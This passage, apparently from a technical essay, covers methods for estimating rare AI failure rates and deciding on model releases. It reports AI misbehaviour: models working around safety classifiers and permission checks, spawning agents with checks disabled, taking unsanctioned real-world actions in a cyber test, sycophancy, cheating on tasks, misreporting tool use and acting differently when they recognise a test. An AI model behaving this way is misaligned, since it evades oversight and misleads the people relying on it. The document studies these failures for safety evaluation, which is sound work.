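| Last token's activations at one layer, then toxicity score | 0.0000293 | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score alone | 0.0000479 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.0000700 | 0.18 |

Activations help most early on, when the text written so far is too short for the toxicity score to be very informative. With a random signal, 91% of the runs found no failures. The average across all runs was 73% above the reference rate, but this gap may be due to chance rather than bias, because the runs varied so much that an average of 40 of them would typically be off by about 90%.

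Even with the best signal, a single run's typical error was larger than the true rate of 0.0000124. To bring the error down to 30% of that rate, a developer would need about 415,000 samples, roughly half the 900,000 needed with ordinary sampling.

Liu and colleagues also report results for three harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with failure rates from 0.25% to 3.8%, which are high enough for ordinary sampling to work. Their estimates for the two more common failures varied at least as much as they would have with ordinary sampling and the same number of answers (1,024). Their estimates for the rarest failure varied less than half as much as they would have with ordinary sampling. Each result comes from only five runs.

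With weighted ensemble sampling, a developer can also widen the definition of a failure later and still get accurate estimates from the old samples. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples, the estimates guided by activations were within about 2% of the new rate. Two methods that sample from an altered distribution, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low because their samples were concentrated on stories that met the original definition.

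### Measuring a fine-tune's effect on a rare failure

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rate of a rare failure before and after fine-tuning. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords in a way that always takes the same time. A failure is an ordinary comparison, whose timing can leak information about the secret. The original and fine-tuned models each usually produce no failures in 2,000 answers.

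They make the failure common by reversing the fine-tune and then going further in the same direction. At each step of an answer, they compare the token probabilities of the two models and calculate

ln p_α = ln p_original + α(ln p_original − ln p_tuned) + a constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Positive values exaggerate whatever the fine-tune removed. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12.1%.

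Next, they assume that the log of the failure rate follows a straight line in α. They don't need a second measurement to find the slope, because it equals the average, over the answers that failed, of how fast each answer's log probability changes with α. If the slope were 1.6, the original model's rate would be

0.121 × e^(−4.5 × 1.6) = 0.00009

and the fine-tuned model's would be 0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.6), or 0.000018. The fine-tune would have made the failure five times rarer.

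In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method needs up to about 1,000 graded answers, plus some ungraded ones for choosing α, and works for rates down to about one in 100,000. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

A factor of three is still too rough for many interventions. If the errors for the two models were independent and roughly normal on a log scale, a developer could reliably detect only drops of about 14-fold or more. In practice, the two errors should partly cancel because both estimates come from the same answers. If the slope in the example were 1.6 but was estimated as 1.5, the fine-tuned model's estimated rate would be 73% too high, but the estimated effect would shrink only from 5.0-fold to 4.5-fold. The larger danger is that the line bends between α = 4.5 and the two models the developer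 cares about.

### Calculating the rate from the weights

All these methods need examples of the failure, or at least of answers or activations that come close to it, and these are sometimes too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating how often that code occurs is easy, because the codes behave like random numbers.

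The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their experiments, wants to estimate failure rates from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical failure that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get a rate of 10⁻¹⁸, instead of needing about 10¹⁸ samples. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a similar case in which three neurons each check a different detail of the input, and something bad happens only if all three are active. An algorithm might detect that combination in the network without identifying an input that would cause it.

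Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for one simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer of an MLP takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues use cumulants to summarise how the activations are distributed at each layer, instead of running inputs through the network. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones describe how the distribution differs from a normal one. Passing cumulants from layer to layer is called cumulant propagation.

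A network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the other computes 4x₁ − 3x₂, so both have variance 25 (9 + 16) and they are uncorrelated. Replacing negative values with zero raises each mean to 2.0 and reduces each variance to 8.5. If the output is the sum of the two units, its mean is 4.0 and its variance is 17.

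Treating this output as normally distributed gives an estimate that it exceeds 10 in 7.3% of cases. But cutting off the negative values has made the distribution lopsided, which the third cumulant measures. A standard correction using the third cumulant raises the estimate to 10.3%. The exact answer is 9.5%, so the correction reduces the error by about two thirds, and it doesn't require running the network.

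Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on MLPs with 256 units per layer. With four hidden layers, the algorithms matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling using 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations, and sometimes did better. With two layers they needed about 1,000 times fewer, but with eight layers the most detailed version was worse than sampling. The algorithms did especially well on rare events. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, one version had an error below 30% using the same number of operations as 5,695 samples, while ordinary sampling with that many operations is less accurate than guessing zero.

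The mechanistic estimation algorithms use fewer operations than sampling, but according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they often take longer in practice because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

A more serious limitation is that the weights have to be random. In a wide random network, the activations are close to normally distributed, so a few low cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record which ones matter during training and update that record with each step, but says this is much harder than its work so far. The inputs also have to follow a known mathematical distribution, which real conversations do not.

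### How hard small trained networks are

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that even tiny trained networks are hard to analyse. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The challenge is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling would.

A network with ten weights is enough to handle a list of two numbers. Researchers estimated its error rate by dividing its possible inputs into regions where the output is a simple linear formula, then checking each region. A handful of calculations gave a rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured one, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a list of three numbers and a network with 32 weights, they had to exploit approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.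 Even then, the method was only about as efficient as sampling.

Checking every region is impractical for a network with 432 weights that handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. Researchers instead worked out what some of its 16 hidden units do. For example, one approximately tracks the largest number so far, and another tracks the largest number with one position left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the remaining units in the trained network had too many connections to analyse this way, and small errors in the description of each unit added up. This partial understanding did not yield a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, while sampling gives one in a fraction of a second.

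### From a failure rate to a forecast

Most of these methods estimate the failure rate of an existing model, and only some can help predict the effect of an intervention.

| Method | What it estimates | What the developer must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Failures when a model gets many more requests | The model and representative requests |
| Importance sampling | One model's failure rate on given requests | The model and an altered version that fails more |
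| Weighted ensemble sampling | One model's failure rate on a given request | The model and a signal for grouping answers |
| Reversing a fine-tune (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Failure rates before and after a fine-tune | Both models |
| Cumulant propagation | How often a random network's output crosses a threshold | The weights and the distribution of inputs |

Jones and colleagues forecast the effect of one intervention, releasing a model to many more users. To forecast the effect of changing the model itself, a developer would have to make the change, measure the elicitation probabilities again, and compare the extrapolations from before and after. Because these extrapolations are typically off by a factor of 6 to 47, the comparison could reveal only a very large effect.

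Importance sampling also needs the changed model, but a steered model exists as soon as someone adds the vector. The developer can reuse one batch of graded answers for every candidate. Say 300 of 1,000 answers from an altered model are failures. To estimate the failure rate at each of the 110 steering settings, the developer calculates how likely each of those 300 answers is under that setting and weights it by the ratio of that probability to its probability under the altered model. That takes 33,000 passes through the model and no new grades. The developer still has to run the model at every setting, but this is less work than generating and grading new answers for each one. The estimate will be too low for any setting that causes a new kind of failure, because the batch will contain few or no examples of it.

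A real forecast would predict the effect before anyone applied the steering vector. The rule that Reichherzer and colleagues use to find their slope could provide one, because it holds for anything that changes the model's probabilities smoothly, including steering strength. The developer collects failures from the unsteered model, with importance sampling if necessary, and calculates how fast each failure's log probability would change as steering strength increases from zero. The average of these rates, weighted to correct for any importance sampling, is the slope of the log failure rate. If the slope is −3 per unit of strength, a strength of 0.1 should multiply the failure rate by e^(−0.3), reducing it by about 26%.

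This method applies attribution patching to a failure rate. One backward pass per failure would give the slope of the failure rate for every steering direction, so a developer could rank thousands of directions using the same few hundred failures. Like other uses of attribution patching, it would be unreliable for large changes, and it would miss failures that only strong steering produces. A developer would need to check some of the forecasts by sampling from the steered model.

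Cumulant propagation could in principle forecast an intervention without any examples of failure. The developer would repeat the calculation with the changed weights. Wu and colleagues also used the gradients of its estimates to train a small network to imitate another, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training did. Wu and Hilton suggest training a network in this way to lower its own estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, as developers already do. If it is calculated from the weights, training could reduce a failure that nobody has observed, but such estimates would first have to work for trained networks.

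## Deciding before a release that cannot be undone

Until such estimates work for trained networks, a developer about to release a model has to rely on tests and rough forecasts. If these are wrong, the harm depends partly on how much of the release the developer can take back.

### What a developer can take back

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

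OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

The update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI could have detected this by testing the combined model for sycophancy, but not by testing each change separately.

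OpenAI restored its old model within days, but it couldn't undo the conversations people had already had with the new one. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them may have acted on what the model told them.

| Step | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or fine-tuning a copy in the laboratory | Reload the old weights | Nothing |
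| Updating a model that the developer hosts | Switch back to the old version | The conversations and their consequences |
| Publishing the weights | Impossible | Every downloaded copy |

Even a laboratory test belongs in the first row only if the model can't reach anyone outside. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

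Withdrawing a hosted model has its own drawbacks. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 because of a newly reported way around its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how much users already missed it. The model returned in July, according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026).

Amazon can't withdraw Ergo in this way. It released the model's weights for anyone to download on 1 December 2026, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. If Ergo turned out to be sycophantic, Amazon could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it couldn't change the system prompt on other people's computers or delete their copies.

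### A test before release is a forecast

A pre-release test runs the changed model directly, but its results are only a forecast of what the release will do, because the test involves fewer people, a shorter time and different situations. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

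Larger tests have similar gaps. For the audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator held about 4,100 sessions with the model, playing the users and setting up the tools. Anthropic notes that the scenarios didn't come from real use, most were in English, and few were very long. It adds that the investigator also played any other AI agents, and that real agents may interact differently.

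The model may also recognise that it is being tested. For its more recent models, Anthropic has an AI investigator examine each audit transcript with tools that translate the model's activations into text. A judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that this recognition affected something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026.

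As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't report how much the recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Either direction is possible. In some of the transcripts Anthropic examined for Mythos 5.1, the model privately suspected a test and behaved well. In others, it concluded that the situation was fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse, and then complied anyway. It might have refused the same request from a real user, in which case the test made the model look worse than it is.

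A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that an intervention's effect can change a lot between versions of a model. The task gave the model a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that called the task a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The result is tentative and comes from one task. Still, a developer who had measured the effect on Fable 5.1 and used it to correct Fable 5.2's test results would have corrected by 4 percentage points instead of 27.

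Measurements of how well models recognize tests have their own biases. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the ranking of models can depend on which model wrote the real-use transcripts in the comparison, and that a prompt that gets one model to identify tests well can leave another doing hardly better than chance.

### Replaying real conversations

Using real conversations can make a test more like the release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled conversations that users had held with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. They used the share of replies with each kind as the forecast.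 After the release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

This largely solved the problem of recognition. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It called 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six kinds of traditional test tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. GPT-5.2 had written all the transcripts, so the bias that Li and colleagues found can't explain the difference. (Recognising a test doesn't necessarily affect the result. One of the six was a mathematics competition, which is hard to mistake for anything else.)

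OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the forecasts, which covered three releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual test 7 times. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 changes they list, replaying was right 20 times and the usual test 16 times.

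For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. Replaying came closer to the actual rate than this assumption did for 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. It did better on the kinds whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, coming closer for 8 of 11. The researchers had filed forecasts before the release, but they improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

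The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors remained when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so the cause was a difference between the replay software and the real product, not a change in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without that difference.

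OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At the 2.5 billion messages a day cited earlier for ChatGPT, a failure at that rate would happen 12,500 times a day. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it wouldn't show a user growing dependent on the model over several weeks.

If an unreleased agent used real tools during a replay, it could do the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested the simulations by asking a model to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. When the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code and a record of past tool responses, among other things, the model chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by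 chance.

A developer with no traffic of its own could replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold in a comparison that covered only ChatGPT. People who download a model may also fine-tune it or remove its safeguards, which records of ordinary chats don't include.

### How accurate the forecast has to be

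The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a candidate which fails brings nothing and costs only the run. A bad release can cost far more. Let L be that loss, B the benefit of a good release, and q the chance that the release is good, given everything the developer knows. Releasing is worth qB − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive when

q > L/(B + L)

If L equals B, the chance of success has to be above 50%. If L is ten times B, it has to be above 91%.

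Take the same forecast as before, which flags 80% of good candidates and rejects 80% of bad ones (s = t = 0.8), and a candidate with a 10% chance of success. A favourable forecast raises that chance to 31%. This was enough to justify a $100 run, but it isn't enough to justify a release with L equal to B. The developer would hold back whatever the forecast was, so the forecast is worth nothing. For a favourable forecast to justify the release, it must satisfy

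psB > (1 − p)(1 − t)L

With these numbers, t must be above 0.91 if L equals B, and above 0.991 if L is ten times B. The table gives the share of bad releases that the forecast must reject, with s still at 0.8.

| Chance of success before the forecast | L = B | L = 10B | L = 100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.1% | 99.91% |
| 50% | 20% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 90% | Release anyway | 28% | 92.8% |

A forecast that flagged 80% of candidates at random would reach the 20% in the middle row, so any forecast with real information is enough for that row.

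Most models that get close to release probably belong in the bottom row. For them, a forecast becomes more useful as the stakes rise, until the stakes are so high that only a very accurate forecast is useful. With a 90% chance of success and L equal to B, even an unfavourable forecast leaves a 69% chance of success, so the developer releases regardless. Once L is more than 2.25 times B, an unfavourable forecast is a reason to stop. The forecast is most valuable when L is nine times B, where it is worth 0.54B. When L is more than 36 times B, even a favourable forecast isn't enough to justify release.

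Developers can combine several checks instead of perfecting one. If a candidate with a 10% chance of success passes two independent checks, each with s = t = 0.8, its chance rises to 64%, enough to justify release when L equals B. Passing four such checks raises it to 97%, enough when L is ten times B. These figures hold only if the checks' errors are independent. Test recognition makes that unlikely, since a model that behaves well because it recognises one test will probably recognise the next. OpenAI's offline evaluations and its A/B test of GPT-4o were both favourable, but neither measured sycophancy, so the A/B test added little evidence about it.

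### The value of waiting

Releasing now can be a mistake even if the release is worthwhile on average. Arrow and Fisher showed this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If people may later learn how valuable the land is in its natural state, leaving it alone has extra value, because they can still develop it later but can't restore it once it's developed.

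Suppose publishing a model's weights has a 0.8 probability of going well, for a gain of 10, and a 0.2 probability of going badly, for a loss of 30. Publishing now is worth 2 on average (8 − 6). Suppose also that hosting the model for six months first would show whether publishing would go well, but that the delay would reduce the gain to 9. A developer who waits would publish only if the result was good, so waiting is worth 7.2 on average (0.8 × 9).

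Waiting therefore gains 5.2. The quasi-option value that Arrow and Fisher identified is slightly larger, at 6, because it compares waiting and learning (7.2) with waiting the same six months and learning nothing (1.2). *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while a related measure from investment theory gives the net value of waiting. The developer needs the second measure because it subtracts the benefit lost through delay.

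A common objection is that waiting can also hurt people, because some of the help a model would have given them during those six months is lost for good. The OECD likewise notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that benefits as well as costs can be irreversible. The calculation can include this loss. In the example, waiting would be the worse choice only if the delay reduced the benefit from 10 to below 2.5. But if a bad release lost only 5, publishing now would be worth 7, and waiting would be worse if the benefit fell below 8.75.

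L should also include only the harm that the release adds. If similar weights are already public, keeping another set private prevents less harm. If the developer learns nothing from waiting, the delay in the example just loses 0.8. A developer who postpones a release without planning what to measure in the meantime has no quasi-option value to offset that loss.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can often learn more, and lose less to delay, by releasing the model to some people first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Holding the model back from everyone would have left those flaws in place. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that wider access would depend on how this limited release went. He names only one earlier model that its developer at first held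 back from the public, OpenAI's GPT-2.

Each stage is a direct run on real users, with a smaller loss if it goes badly. Suppose the developer in the example first releases a hosted version to 1% of users, so a bad model loses 0.3 instead of 30. If this stage exposes 90% of bad models and never rejects a good one, the plan is worth about 6.5, compared with 2 for publishing immediately. The stage would be worthwhile even if it exposed only 14% of bad models.

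A stage can also reveal failures too rare to show up in a replay. At ChatGPT's scale, 1% of users send about 25 million messages a day, so a failure that happens once in a million messages would occur about 25 times a day, though someone would still have to notice it. A company can add an even earlier stage by having its own staff use the model. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

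A staged release can still miss problems, as OpenAI's did in 2025. Its A/B test of GPT-4o involved real users and risked only a small loss, but OpenAI measured what those users liked. A stage also misses harm that takes longer to develop than the stage lasts. The first users may differ from later ones, too. For example, a cybersecurity firm's experience with a model does little to predict how the model will treat someone who asks for advice during a personal crisis.

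Publishing a model's weights differs in kind from the earlier stages of a release. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in Anthropic's safeguards, which Anthropic can relax for a few vetted customers, watch what happens, and tighten again. But anyone who downloads a model's weights chooses which safeguards to keep. A developer can learn from months of hosted use how the model behaves with its safeguards, but not what people will do without them. The developer can narrow this gap by fine-tuning the model as a hostile user might before publishing the weights.

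Staging also gives little protection when a single failure causes most of the loss, for example if the model helps one person make a weapon that kills many people. Restricting access to 1% of users makes such a failure less likely during that stage but doesn't reduce the harm if it happens. So the developer has to find the danger before the first stage, by forecasting it or by testing the model in an environment where it can't affect anyone outside. The UK AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

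## Testing a forecasting method before relying on it

To find out how often a forecasting method is right, a developer has to compare its forecasts with the results of direct runs. This is easy when runs take little compute, but then the developer could run every candidate and hardly needs a forecast. Forecasts are more useful when runs take a lot of compute, but they are also harder to check. The problem is worse when a danger is too serious to test for, because nobody can check a forecast of it without taking the risk.

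Measuring s, the share of working interventions that a forecasting method flags, can require many runs. If s is 0.8 and one candidate in ten works, a developer needs 16 working candidates to measure s with a standard error of 0.1, and has to run about 160 candidates to find them. That costs $67 for steering runs at 42 cents each, $80,000 for agent-benchmark passes at $500 each, and $48 billion for pretraining runs at $300 million each. In practice, developers test a method where runs are cheap and hope it is similarly accurate where they are expensive.

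### Forecasting the effect of a prompt edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at Anthropic on three tools that read a model's activations. Researchers use such tools to explain why a model did something, and a good explanation should help predict what the model will do when part of the prompt changes. Prompt edits take very little compute, so Karvonen and colleagues could run thousands of them to find their actual effects.

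The CHIVE system (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) gives a model real user conversations, mostly from WildChat, and collects 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for odd behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each answer for the behaviour, using the same yes-or-no question throughout.

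One user's script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2. Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the parameters a and b, with no other change, reduced the wrong answers to 1 in 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because Opus had selected each one for testing. For Gemma, 1,294 claims passed the quality checks. The run cost about $3,300 in fees, or roughly $2.50 per usable claim.

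One of those checks was to redo each edit from a description and see whether the effect recurred. About 90% of the claims passed. The check is useful because any edit also changes the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that researchers can't credit an effect to the intended change until they know how much the output shifts under edits that keep the meaning the same.

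### Three tools against a plain reading

The forecaster in the main test was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and a claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In one version it had nothing else to go on. In the others it could make up to five calls to one of the tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation
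- an SAE, which lists the most active features with a short label for each

The forecaster's tools could only read activations, because a forecaster that could change the prompt or the activations would be doing something close to running the intervention directly.

The table gives the AUROC for the Gemma claims, with two other models as forecasters for comparison. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

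| What the forecaster had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus the activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus the natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus the SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's forecasts, and two made them clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they varied the number of calls and the amount of text per call, and when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts. They also got the same result with a second model, Qwen3-8B.

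Without the top row of the table, the SAE's score of 0.812 would look like a success, since guessing scores 0.5.

The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a reader could already see both in the conversation. The forecaster needed to know whether one caused the other. Among 479 claims in which the edit mattered, the autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link for three. It contained weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these to the plain reading raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

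Some output misled the forecaster. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of a different function. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the forecaster concluded that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its probability for the true claim from 56% to 32%.

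### Cases without a known answer

Researchers can measure the effect of these edits by making them, so the test is useful only as a guide to harder questions. In a shorter account of the study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues explain why the result may not carry over. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. In its system cards, Anthropic applies the tools to more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may be represented more clearly in the activations. Anthropic also tends to use the tools there to make claims about what a model believed, rather than to predict the effect of an edit.

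Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, adds another reason in a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. Every behaviour in the test depends on something in the prompt that an editor can change, which favours a forecaster that reads the prompt. Marks expects the tools to be most useful where such experiments are hard to design. For example, a model might avoid harming someone because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. To check this, a developer would need a completely realistic scenario in which the model could do serious harm.

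The tools have also helped to find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into models, often by revealing a concept in the activations that was nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out like this.

Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as no more than "suggestive evidence". The tools' failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes isn't encouraging for harder ones. Claims about a model's beliefs often imply a prediction too. If a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check, this is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it considered the bypass illegitimate. Most of the case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tools added.

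A developer who wants to forecast an effect they can't check therefore has to judge from successes on artificially altered models and a failure on natural behaviour. The failure is probably the better guide, because nobody planted the ordinary model's behaviour for someone to find. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) responds that activations can reveal which internal representations carry an intervention's influence. That helps explain an effect someone has already measured, but it doesn't show that activations help forecast one.

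### Training a model to predict its own responses

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own conversations and trained each model to answer yes or no to about 40,000 claims about edits. On new conversations, both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC. They also got better at predicting whether they would change an answer if someone removed a hint from the prompt, a task that wasn't in the training data.

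The hint results can be expressed as s and t, where t is the share of ineffective edits that the forecast rejects. The trained Qwen3-8B had an s of 0.82 and a t of 0.91 when the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, but an s of 0.83 and a t of only 0.47 when the hint was a cue about the answer to an exam question. A developer who applied the t measured on moral disputes to the exam questions would have expected 9 false alarms per 100 harmless hints but got 53.

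The trained models seem to have learned about behaviour in general rather than introspected. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on narrower tasks.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also found an advantage. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a separate "observer" role, partly by rewarding accurate probabilities for the effects of CHIVE-style edits. In five tests of behavior such as lying, cheating or giving in to pressure, the observer's AUROC averaged 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored below 0.7. But these tests mostly concerned what the model had already done, so they don't show that it can forecast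 an edit's effect better than an outsider can.

### Why an accurate predictor can choose badly

AUROC measures how well a method ranks the whole list of claims, but a developer who is screening acts only on those at the top. Ma and Zhao (2026) show how much this difference matters in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, a study of predictors used in place of costly experiments in chemistry, materials science and machine learning.

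People often judge such predictors by R², which is

1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared differences from the average result)

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1. Suppose 500 candidates are worth 1 and another 500 are worth 0, and a predictor gets every value exactly right except for one worthless candidate, which it rates at 1.1. The squared errors add up to 1.21 and the squared differences from the mean add up to 250, so R² is 0.995. Yet the worthless candidate has the highest prediction, so a developer who runs only the top candidate gets the worst possible result.

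A predictor with a very low R² can also choose correctly. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1, and the predictor rates them at 0 and 10, its R² is −161 but it still ranks the better candidate first. A predictor is good enough for choosing between candidates if it never reverses the order of two whose true values differ by more than the developer can tolerate.

The more candidates a predictor screens, the more it tends to overestimate the one it ranks highest. If all the candidates are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the top-ranked candidate is the one with the largest overestimate, which averages 1.5σ among 10 candidates and 3.2σ among 1,000. Ma and Zhao prove that, for a broad class of errors that average zero, the average overestimate can't exceed 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates. If the candidates differ in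 quality, the top prediction is high partly because that candidate is better, so the overestimate is smaller.

### Auditing what the predictor selects

The obvious check is to run a random sample of candidates and count how many the predictor badly overrates. If that share is p, the chance that its favourite among N candidates is one of them can be as high as

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is 1% and N is 100, this is 63%. It can also be zero if the overrated candidates never reach the top of the ranking.

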